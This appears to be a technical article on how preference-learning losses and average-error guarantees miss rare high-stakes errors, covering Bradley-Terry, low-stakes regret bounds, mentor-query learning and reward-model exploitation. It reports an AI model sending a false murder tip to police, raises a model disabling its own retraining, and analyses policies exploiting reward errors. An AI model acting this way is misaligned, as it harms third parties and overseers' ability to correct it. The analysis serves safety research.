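# Loss functions for preference learning when rare errors carry most of the stakes

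## What does a preference-learning loss measure?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which models learn what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. Its best-known use is in training language models. People can usually pick the better of two answers even when they could not write down what makes an answer good, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences and train another model to predict them. Third, they sample answers from the language model, score each one with the preference model, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

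A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one the judge preferred. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to give any single output a numerical score. The policy is the language model that then learns to obtain high scores. No person reads most of the policy's outputs during this training, so the policy learns from the reward model's scores in place of the judge's, including the mistaken ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

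Researchers commonly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. *RightDiff* (2026), which proposes a way of training reward models, reports this accuracy for each subset of RewardBench, a set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Every pair within a subset counts equally, so misranking a pair that differs by a misplaced comma lowers the accuracy as much as misranking a pair in which one answer contains a poisonous recipe.

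Counting every mistake equally does little damage when all mistakes are about equally harmful. But if a handful of cases carry most of the harm, a model can be right nearly always and still be dangerous. The loss function used to train the reward model counts pairs in much the same way, so the problem affects training as well as testing.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, larger for worse predictions, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the average of these numbers down. The standard loss for reward models comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Most preference tuning still relies on it, according to Lambert, whose derivation runs as follows. Suppose each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge who compares i with j picks i with probability

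P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), and divide top and bottom by e^(rᵢ). The result is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For a preference pair, let g be the score gap: the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. The model then gives probability σ(g) to the choice the judge made, and the Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

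loss(g) = −ln σ(g) = ln(1 + e^(−g)).

A score gap of zero means even odds and gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 4.6 gives a loss of 0.01 if it is in the right direction and 4.61 if it is in the wrong direction. The training objective is the unweighted mean of these losses over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this makes the procedure a logistic regression on score differences.

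The formula uses only the differences between scores. If every comparison is between outputs for the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. These comparisons therefore can't determine how the overall level of scores on a medical question compares with the level on a request for a limerick.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair pulls on the model. Differentiating with respect to the gap gives

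slope = σ(g) − 1,

which is minus the probability that the model assigns to the choice the judge did not make. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4.6 points the slope is −0.99. At even odds it is −0.5, and for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 4.6 points it is −0.01. The label decides which output's score should rise, the gap decides how hard the pull is, and no other quantity appears. One judge may have rejected an answer because it would have killed someone and another because of a comma. At the same gap, their labels produce the same slope.

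That statement holds for the scores. The parameters of the network also depend on a further factor, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

(σ(g) − 1) × ∇(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where ∇ stands for the rate at which the score difference changes as the parameters move. Under a smoothness assumption, this last factor grows at most in proportion to the distance between the network's internal representations of the two outputs. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal gaps and found that the gradients within each group still increased with that distance. On RewardBench the weakest updates came from the reasoning pairs, where a correct solution and a subtly broken one look almost alike. Safety pairs lay much farther apart, since a refusal looks nothing like a compliant answer.

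In that benchmark the distance factor happens to favour safety, but it has no general connection with harm. A prescription with one zero too many differs from the correct one by a single character, so the pair would probably behave like the reasoning pairs. Xie and colleagues rescale each pair's loss to offset the effect of distance, which improved results on the reasoning category by over 5%, but their correction has no term for harm either.

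### Confidence and consequence

Suppose many judges compare the same two outputs and a share p of them prefers the first. Let g now be the first output's score minus the second's. The average loss is

p · ln(1 + e^(−g)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^g).

Its slope is σ(g) − p, which is zero when σ(g) = p. The best gap is therefore

g = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds with which judges choose the first output. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where contributors compare videos, gives the usual reading of the scale: a video stands one point above another if it is e (about 2.7) times more likely to be rated better.

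Suppose 99% of judges prefer an output without a misplaced comma to the same output with one, and 99% also prefer a safe recipe to a poisonous one. Both pairs call for a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, because the gap reflects how confidently one can predict a judge's choice and is unaffected by the consequences of a wrong choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, using a spelling mistake and dangerously incorrect medical advice, both of which judges would reject nearly every time.

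Even if judges could be more consistent about the recipe, they could not be consistent enough to make the gap proportional to the harm. If 99.99% of them rejected the poison, the gap would rise to ln 9,999, or 9.2, which is only twice the gap for the comma. If the poison were 10,000 times as harmful as the comma, a proportional gap would be about 46,000. Judges would then have to err with odds of one in e^46,000, and no group of people is that reliable.

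Agreement can also be lower where the stakes are higher. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Their agreement was poor on all eight, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum. The ratings diverged most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies. One looked first for direct harm, while another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. The study had only three raters, and they rated answers instead of choosing between pairs. But if judges split 60 to 40 over a pair about suicide, the best Bradley-Terry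 gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, which is less than a tenth of the gap for the comma.

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model reply that choice frequencies carry some information about how much better one option is, because people choose less consistently when two options are close. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) set out this argument and tested how much of that information a model picks up, using small synthetic datasets in which they knew the true value of every item. They measured the correlation between the true distances between items and the distances between the learned scores. For a plain Bradley-Terry model, it was 0.53 when simulated judges always chose the better item and 0.50 when the choices came from a psychological model of noisy decisions. Their own method, which also uses the time judges take to answer, reached 0.67 and 0.56, respectively.

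The 0.53 is the more surprising of the two Bradley-Terry results. When judges always choose the better item, their choice frequencies don't show how strongly they prefer it, so the model must have obtained its distances elsewhere, most plausibly from the tendency of neural networks to give similar items similar scores. Real datasets resemble this case because they usually contain only one label for each pair. With one label, the observed share p is 1, and the formula ln(p/(1 − p)) has no finite value. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting such labels without any constraint could push the gaps towards infinity, and that the smoothness of the network helps keep them finite. The gap on a critical pair then depends largely on which other pairs the network treats as similar to it.

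Magnitudes matter when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky action that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good result is worth 1, the mediocre result 0, and the catastrophe −X, and that the risky action has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The risky action is then worth 0.99 − 0.01X on average, so it is the better choice only when X is below 99. The three outcomes have the same order at X = 10 and at X = 10,000, so their order alone doesn't determine which action is better.

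Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training procedure that receives only choices between outputs can always select the best available policy. The proof needs only two prompts and two policies. For example, one policy might give the better answer to a medical question and the other the better answer to a question of style. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their preference data are identical, so any procedure must return the same policy to both, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

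The theorem assumes that labels always identify the better answer. If labels are noisy, Bradley-Terry might recover the missing weights from how often labellers choose each answer, but only if those frequencies reflect importance. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted the labellers' amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained only on choices. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, which scored both models on predicting amounts of money when only one had been trained on them. Still, the comparison suggests that labellers can supply information about importance that Bradley-Terry training fails to extract from choices.

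The trade-offs between prompts occur whether or not anyone supplies that information. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start. A plain average gives no reason to expect the critical pairs to be among the 73% that do not get worse.

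Judges prefer outputs for many reasons, so even a perfect measure of how strongly they prefer an output would differ from a measure of harm. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined 26,804 choices that clinicians made between the answers of 13 language models. In about 5,200 of these comparisons, the same clinician had also rated both answers for safety. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of them and strictly worse in 4.0%. Most of the 46.0% are ties, as expected when both answers are harmless, so the figure suggests that choices reveal little about safety rather than that clinicians like dangerous answers. The 4.0% are more troubling because they amount to about 200 pairs on which Bradley-Terry training would raise the score of the answer the clinician considered more harmful. Length, clarity and completeness together explained the choices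 slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

The literature on reward models also uses "severity" to mean the margin by which a rejected output outscores the preferred one, regardless of harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the word this way when it objects that ranking accuracy treats all errors alike. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a loss designed for graded feedback cut the reward model's mean margin among its errors on RewardBench from 3.827 to 0.501. Making a reward model less confidently wrong is an improvement, but a poisonous recipe that narrowly outscores a safe one still ranks first.

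### Average error

Bradley-Terry training is an instance of a much older scheme. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a finite sample allows one to infer, takes a model h, a random case Z from some distribution μ, and a loss ℓ(h; Z). The expected risk of the model is its average loss over that distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h; Z)], with Z drawn from μ.

Nobody knows μ exactly, so training minimises the average loss over a sample of n cases instead, a strategy that goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, state the guarantee that theorists then look for. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the trained model hₙ should satisfy

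R(hₙ) ≤ (the lowest achievable risk) + ε.

Much of learning theory consists of working out how large n must be for given values of ε and δ. If the loss is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise, and some available model ranks every pair correctly, the guarantee is that, with high probability, the trained reward model misranks at most a share ε of pairs. This bounds the average error on new pairs from the same distribution as the training sample, but it does not limit where in that distribution the errors fall.

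Holland and Tanabe stress that the mean is only one property of the distribution of losses, and that a model with the best possible average loss may do badly on small groups, after a distribution shift, or in rare catastrophes. Errors do cluster in practice, and an average across specialties hides this. In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians found a clinically relevant failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms and in 0.5% of answers about endocrinology.

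The definition of risk leaves ℓ open. If ℓ is the harm that an error causes, R(h) is the expected harm. Some variants of the Bradley-Terry loss add margins or weights to the pairs, but the ordinary version counts each pair once. An invented example shows how much counting each pair once can differ from weighting errors by harm.

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 comparisons, of which 9,990 are routine and 10 are critical. Misranking a routine comparison does 1 unit of harm, and misranking a critical one does 10,000 units. Model A misranks 500 routine comparisons and no critical ones. Model B misranks 98 routine comparisons and 2 critical ones. To compare their Bradley-Terry losses, assume that both models score the two options in every comparison 2 points apart, whether or not they rank them correctly.

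| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine pairs misranked (of 9,990) | 500 | 98 |
| Critical pairs misranked (of 10) | 0 | 2 |
| Ranking accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Mean Bradley-Terry loss | 0.227 | 0.147 |
| Total harm | 500 | 20,098 |

Model B makes a fifth as many errors as Model A and has a lower training loss, but it does 40 times the harm. Its two critical mistakes account for 20,000 of its 20,098 units of harm but add only 0.0004 to its mean loss of 0.147. A developer who required a ranking error of at most 1% would accept Model B and reject Model A. A model whose 100 errors are all routine, with a total harm of 100, would also meet that requirement, as would a model that misranks all ten critical pairs and 90 routine ones, with a total harm of 100,090.

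## When is a small average error good enough?

An average-error guarantee limits how often a model errs. To get from there to a limit on harm, one also needs to know how costly an error can be. Let ε be the error rate and C the cost of the worst possible error. Correct decisions cost nothing and each wrong one costs at most C, so

expected harm per decision ≤ ε × C.

A developer who can accept an expected harm of 0.01 per decision needs an error rate of at most 1% if the worst error causes a harm of 1. If the worst error causes a harm of 10,000, as misranking a critical pair does in the example of Models A and B, the error rate must be at most one in a million.

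The bound has to allow for every error falling on the costliest kind of case, because the guarantee doesn't restrict where errors fall. A model that misranks one comparison in a million, always a critical one, uses up the whole budget. If errors were equally likely on critical and routine comparisons, an error rate of one in 1,100 would stay within the budget, since only one comparison in 1,000 in the example was critical and the average cost of misranking was about 11. At an error rate of one in a million, the rarity of critical cases lowers the bound only if they make up less than a millionth of all comparisons. If costs have no upper limit, the error rate alone doesn't limit the harm.

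### The data that a low error rate requires

Learning theory has standard estimates of how many labelled examples it takes to guarantee a given error rate. They depend on how flexible the available models are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible combination. If one of the available models makes no errors at all, the number of random examples needed grows as

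n ≈ d / ε.

If every available model makes some errors, ε instead stands for how far the trained model's error rate may exceed the best model's, and the number grows as

n ≈ d / ε².

Both formulas leave out constants, logarithms and the required level of confidence.

The d/ε rate comes from the need to see rare cases. If d unusual cases together make up a share ε of the distribution, and the right answer to one gives no clue to the others, a learner has to guess on any it has not seen. A random sample needs about d/ε examples to include d unusual ones. The d/ε² rate comes from comparing imperfect models. Telling apart two models whose error rates differ by ε is like telling a fair coin from one biased by about ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses.

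For an invented model class with d = 1,000, the formulas give these sample sizes:

| Error rate ε | d / ε | d / ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1 quadrillion |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million requires 10,000 times as much data in the better case and 100 million times as much in the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum's dataset has a little over 25,000 pairs.

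When judges disagree, no model can match every label, but noisy labels don't always lead to the worse rate. If 99% of judges prefer the same output in every pair, and some available model always sides with the majority, a refinement of the theory brings the requirement back close to d/ε. If judges instead split 60 to 40, the refined estimate is about five times as large. If no available model always sides with the majority, more data can't bring the error rate below that of the best available model, which may be far above one in a million.

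These are worst-case estimates, and neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than their flexibility would suggest, by generalising from common cases to rare ones. That is a good reason to expect a low average error, but a weaker reason to expect the right result in a critical case that resembles nothing in the training data. A developer who did reach an error rate of one in a million would also have trouble confirming it, since an ordinary test set would contain no errors.

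### Low stakes

A small average error is good enough for most decisions, because people can notice mistakes and correct them. AI alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much. In such a setting, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

The formal version follows a system through T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as intended at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of one output can make to Uₜ. The latency k is the number of steps before a model trained on the data from one decision can make another. The goal is to keep regret, measured against a system that behaves as intended throughout, within

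O(ρ k √T),

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Ignoring the constant, it falls to 0.01 after 10 billion decisions when ρ = 1 and k = 1,000. Raising ρ to 10,000 increases that to 10¹⁸ decisions, 100 million times as many. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, and the bound is of little use unless that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

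Latency includes the time it takes to discover a mistake. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a police website on July 18, 2026, and police learned of it only when the company told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal. The long latency did little damage because the stakes of the error turned out to be low.

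The definition of Uₜ is what justifies looking at averages. Let yₜ be the system's actual output and y*ₜ the output of a system that behaves as intended. Uₜ already assumes intended behaviour after step t, so

Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ).

When one adds up the losses from the individual steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel:

(utility of intended behaviour throughout) − (utility obtained) = Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

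The total shortfall is a plain sum over decisions, even when decisions have long-run effects, so a training method that keeps the average term low also keeps the total harm low.

Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch, provides such a guarantee under certain conditions. If k = 1 and the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys), then the sum stays within O(ρ√T) of what the best fixed model would have achieved. Unlike the guarantees behind the sample sizes above, which need a fixed distribution, this one holds for any sequence of inputs, so online retraining can handle distribution shift. When users start asking new kinds of question, the system does badly for a while, its mistakes enter the training data, and its performance recovers. If each mistake does little harm, so does the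 period of adjustment. The argument also covers shifts that the policy's own optimisation causes, as long as retraining keeps up with them.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Proponents of the low-stakes approach argue informally that if gradient descent gets stuck, it handicaps well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. They add that experience with neural networks is broadly consistent with bounds of this kind. This is reasonable, but a developer who relies on it has an expectation about average performance rather than a proof.

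A harder problem is that nobody can compute Uₜ. Some decisions have effects that appear only years later, and in preference learning the reward model's score has to stand in for utility. Retraining corrects errors that judges can recognise, but if the judges all miss the same kind of error, their new labels will reproduce it.

Even in a low-stakes setting, if humans can't understand what an AI system is doing, a situation may deteriorate through thousands of small decisions, none of which looks important. Splitting a large task into many small decisions and voting on each protects against independent errors, but copies of a policy trained on one reward model tend to make the same errors.

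Retraining also works only while someone can retrain the model. The model's only serious mistake might be to disable the process that would have corrected it. The latency k is then infinite, and the bound is useless however small the average error was until then.

### Catastrophes

An alternative framework for learning starts from catastrophes, events so bad that nobody is willing to let them happen even once. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can ask an oracle, such as a person who reviews transcripts, whether a transcript is catastrophic, but there is no time to ask during a real episode. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could fairly expect it to cope.

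Two numbers measure the agent's performance: the probability of a catastrophe, and the total reward if none occurs. Keeping them separate prevents good routine performance from making up for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, Model B's two critical errors in 10,000 comparisons would appear next to its 99% ranking accuracy. The standard for reward is also easier to meet than usual, because the agent only has to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

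The oracle can judge invented transcripts, so critical cases don't have to turn up in a random sample, which avoids the d/ε wait. With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could make an agent safe by searching every possible environment for one in which it causes a catastrophe, adding that transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until they found none. There are far too many environments for this. A practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second model is rewarded for constructing situations that lead the agent into catastrophe. The agent moves on to a real episode only after getting through a set number of these attempts without causing a catastrophe. Its safety then depends on the adversary being more likely to expose its weaknesses than real situations are.

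The oracle can also fail, because a capable AI system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human reviewer. The oracle therefore has to be more competent than the system it reviews, perhaps with AI assistance. The framework also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe in any environment. This is false if the oracle looks only at outcomes, because some environments produce a disaster no matter how the agent acts. The oracle has to judge whether the agent's decisions were acceptable given what the agent could have known.

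A simpler approach is to keep one score and subtract a large penalty for catastrophes. Its drawback shows up in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Let each option have an ordinary reward R between 0 and 1 and a probability C of catastrophe, and let its payoff be

R − C/τ,

where τ is a small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. With τ = 0.0001, a certain catastrophe costs 10,000. A standard algorithm called Exp3 keeps regret, measured against always choosing the best single option, below

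2.6 × (range of payoffs) × √(T K ln K).

With 10 options, a million steps and no catastrophes, the range is 1 and the bound allows an average regret of about 0.013 per step. With the catastrophe penalty, the range is 10,001 and the bound allows about 126 per step, which is as bad as causing a catastrophe on more than 1% of steps. The algorithm still satisfies a "no-regret" guarantee because average regret tends to zero as the number of steps, T, grows, but it is worthless over any period in which even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

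One way around this is to cap the penalty and let the learner check risky choices. On some steps it inspects the chosen option, for instance in a simulation, instead of acting on it. Inspection becomes more likely as the risk rises, and above a certain level of risk the learner always inspects and never acts. Both the regret and the number of inspections then grow as T^(5/6), and neither depends on τ. This requires at least one option with no risk of catastrophe, and advance estimates of how often to check each choice. No estimate may be too low, and their total may be too high by at most a constant factor. Someone must therefore already know roughly where the danger lies, and ordinary preference labels don't contain that information.

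Some critics object that all these methods rate a policy's decisions one at a time and average the ratings, perhaps with an extra penalty for the worst decision. But what people want from a policy may depend on how its decisions fit together. One wrong character can crash a program, and a second wrong character then does no further harm. If several copies of an AI system have to meet somewhere, the value of each copy's choice depends on what the others choose.

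Policies with the same average error can complete very different numbers of tasks. If there are 100 tasks of 100 steps each, and a single wrong step ruins a task, a policy that errs independently on 1% of steps completes about 37 tasks. A policy that makes 100 errors, all in the same task, also has an average error of 1% per step but completes 99.

Defenders reply that one can score each decision by its marginal effect, given everything that has happened so far, as Uₜ does in the low-stakes argument. A supervisor can penalise the first wrong character heavily and the second one lightly, and can give extra weight to decisions that predictably matter more. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the supervisor must estimate how the rest of the task will go. Marginal effects can also mislead training. For example, if a reward depends on getting three things right and a system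 gets all three wrong, fixing only one of them doesn't increase the reward. A supervisor who labels an isolated preference pair cannot record such dependencies in the label.

### Asking a mentor for help

The probability of surviving many risky steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of getting through 100,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build a theory of learning around this product in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

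At each step their agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened before. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

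regret = Πₜ (mentor's payoff at step t) − Πₜ (agent's payoff at step t),

where Π denotes a product over all steps. Ordinary online learning asks only that the average regret per step tend to zero, which permits 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps and more after that. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero as well.

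The agent can learn about inputs it has not asked the mentor about only if similar inputs call for similar actions. The theory therefore assumes what it calls local generalisation. If the agent faces input x and copies the mentor's action for input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

Even so, the general result is negative. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which an agent queries its mentor tends to zero, its regret tends to 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid this only by querying on some fixed share of steps forever.

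The proof divides the interval of possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. Asking about one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others, and it can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

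For example, with L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries at most a one in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average is one in 40,000, but the agent has only about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps. Its average risk per step is about one in 89,000, which would count as negligible in many safety tests.

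The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the query rate can both vanish if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension together with inputs spread out enough that no small region has too much probability. The other is a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of flexibility that allows an adversary to choose each input. The Littlestone condition excludes some very simple classes, such as the rules that switch from one action to another at some threshold between 0 and 1, which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

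To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor on randomly chosen steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. Before taking an action, it also checks whether the current input is close enough to an earlier one for which the mentor took that same action, and asks the mentor if it isn't. By local generalisation, any remaining mistakes then cause little loss. With the right distance threshold, the number of mistakes times the loss from each one tends to zero.

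The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe an input. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million steps, that means about 100,000 queries with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, halving the regret takes about two million times as many steps. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions. For them, the theorem shows that learning without catastrophe is possible in the long run, but it gives no useful estimate of how much supervision a real system would need. The algorithm also requires heavy computation, because the number of candidate policies it tracks grows exponentially with the VC or Littlestone dimension.

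Local generalisation may be hard to satisfy where it matters most. Two patients whose records differ only by the word "allergic" can need opposite treatments. If the agent's distance measure places those records close together, L must be very large, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L. But some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues show that if any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, even on a familiar input, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even when the mentor's policy has finite VC dimension and the inputs are spread out.

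The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that does equally well will too. The paper presenting the theory suggests that it may be better not to use AI for a task when no nearly safe mentor exists.

People want more from an agent than avoiding catastrophe, which it might manage by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible. In one example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't work out which is which, however cautious or clever it is, but a mentor can tell it.

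Their definition of regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many earlier guarantees compare the two only in situations the agent reaches. By that standard, a robotic car that has crashed does as well as possible from then on, because no driver could do better in a wrecked car. Under the stricter comparison, and with assumptions like those of the earlier paper, total regret and total queries both grow more slowly than T. The dependence on dimension remains just as severe.

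In practice, whether a small average error is good enough depends largely on whether an agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar. In experiments with two video games, agents had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in new levels. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs missed the change. A simple rule of asking for help when a level took too long worked better.

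## What does optimising a policy do to rare reward errors?

A guarantee on a reward model's average error applies to outputs like those that judges compared. Optimising a policy against the reward model shifts its outputs towards those with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake, so an error that was rare in the training data can become common in use.

### Choosing the best of many samples

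The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Suppose that scores and true rewards both lie between −1 and 1. The policy produces one particular bad output with probability 0.001, and the reward model wrongly gives it the top score. The error on that output is at most 2, so if all other scores are right, the average error is at most 0.002. The bad output wins whenever it turns up among the n samples, so the user receives it with probability

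1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

| Samples n | Chance that the user receives the bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

With 1,000 samples, the average error on the outputs users receive can reach 1.26, over 600 times the original figure, although the reward model is the same. An ordinary test would hardly detect the problem, because only about 0.2% of random pairs of the policy's outputs contain the bad one, so ranking accuracy on such pairs could be 99.8%.

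Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form of this calculation. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at score quantile u, where u = 0.99 means that 99% of the policy's outputs score lower. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ piles up near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their results under best-of-n therefore differ by at most

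(range of true rewards) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

This is small until n approaches 1/δ. A trial with 32 samples per prompt can look excellent and give almost no information about what would happen with 10,000.

### What a KL penalty allows

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To stop it from drifting too far from the base policy π₀, developers usually subtract a penalty from the average score and maximise

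E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here U is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy π differs from the old one, in nats if the logarithms are natural. The best policy under this objective gives each output its original probability times e^(U/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

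If the bad output from the example scores 1 point more than every other output, its probability under the best policy is 0.27% at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. A larger β penalty keeps the error rare, but it also limits real improvements that raise the score by the same amount.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that rare outputs stay rare. Raising a bad output's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.014 nats of divergence. The divergence penalty also averages over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is critical, a policy could raise the bad output's probability from 0.1% to 100% on that prompt and add 0.007 nats to the average.

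These examples have bounded scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what can happen without a bound. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. What matters is how quickly the probability of an extreme value falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0,

so that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a number M and however small a number ε one chooses, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. Theorem 3 extends this to language models. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the base.

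The proof moves a little probability a long way. Take a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, scaling all those outputs up by the same factor and the rest down. Since these outputs each score more than t, they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(X > t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression tends to zero as t rises. The average score still stays at least about c higher, however large c is.

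For a concrete case, suppose that P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

With an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, the same change requires close to 10 nats however high the threshold is, but with a normal distribution the number of nats required grows without limit as the threshold rises.

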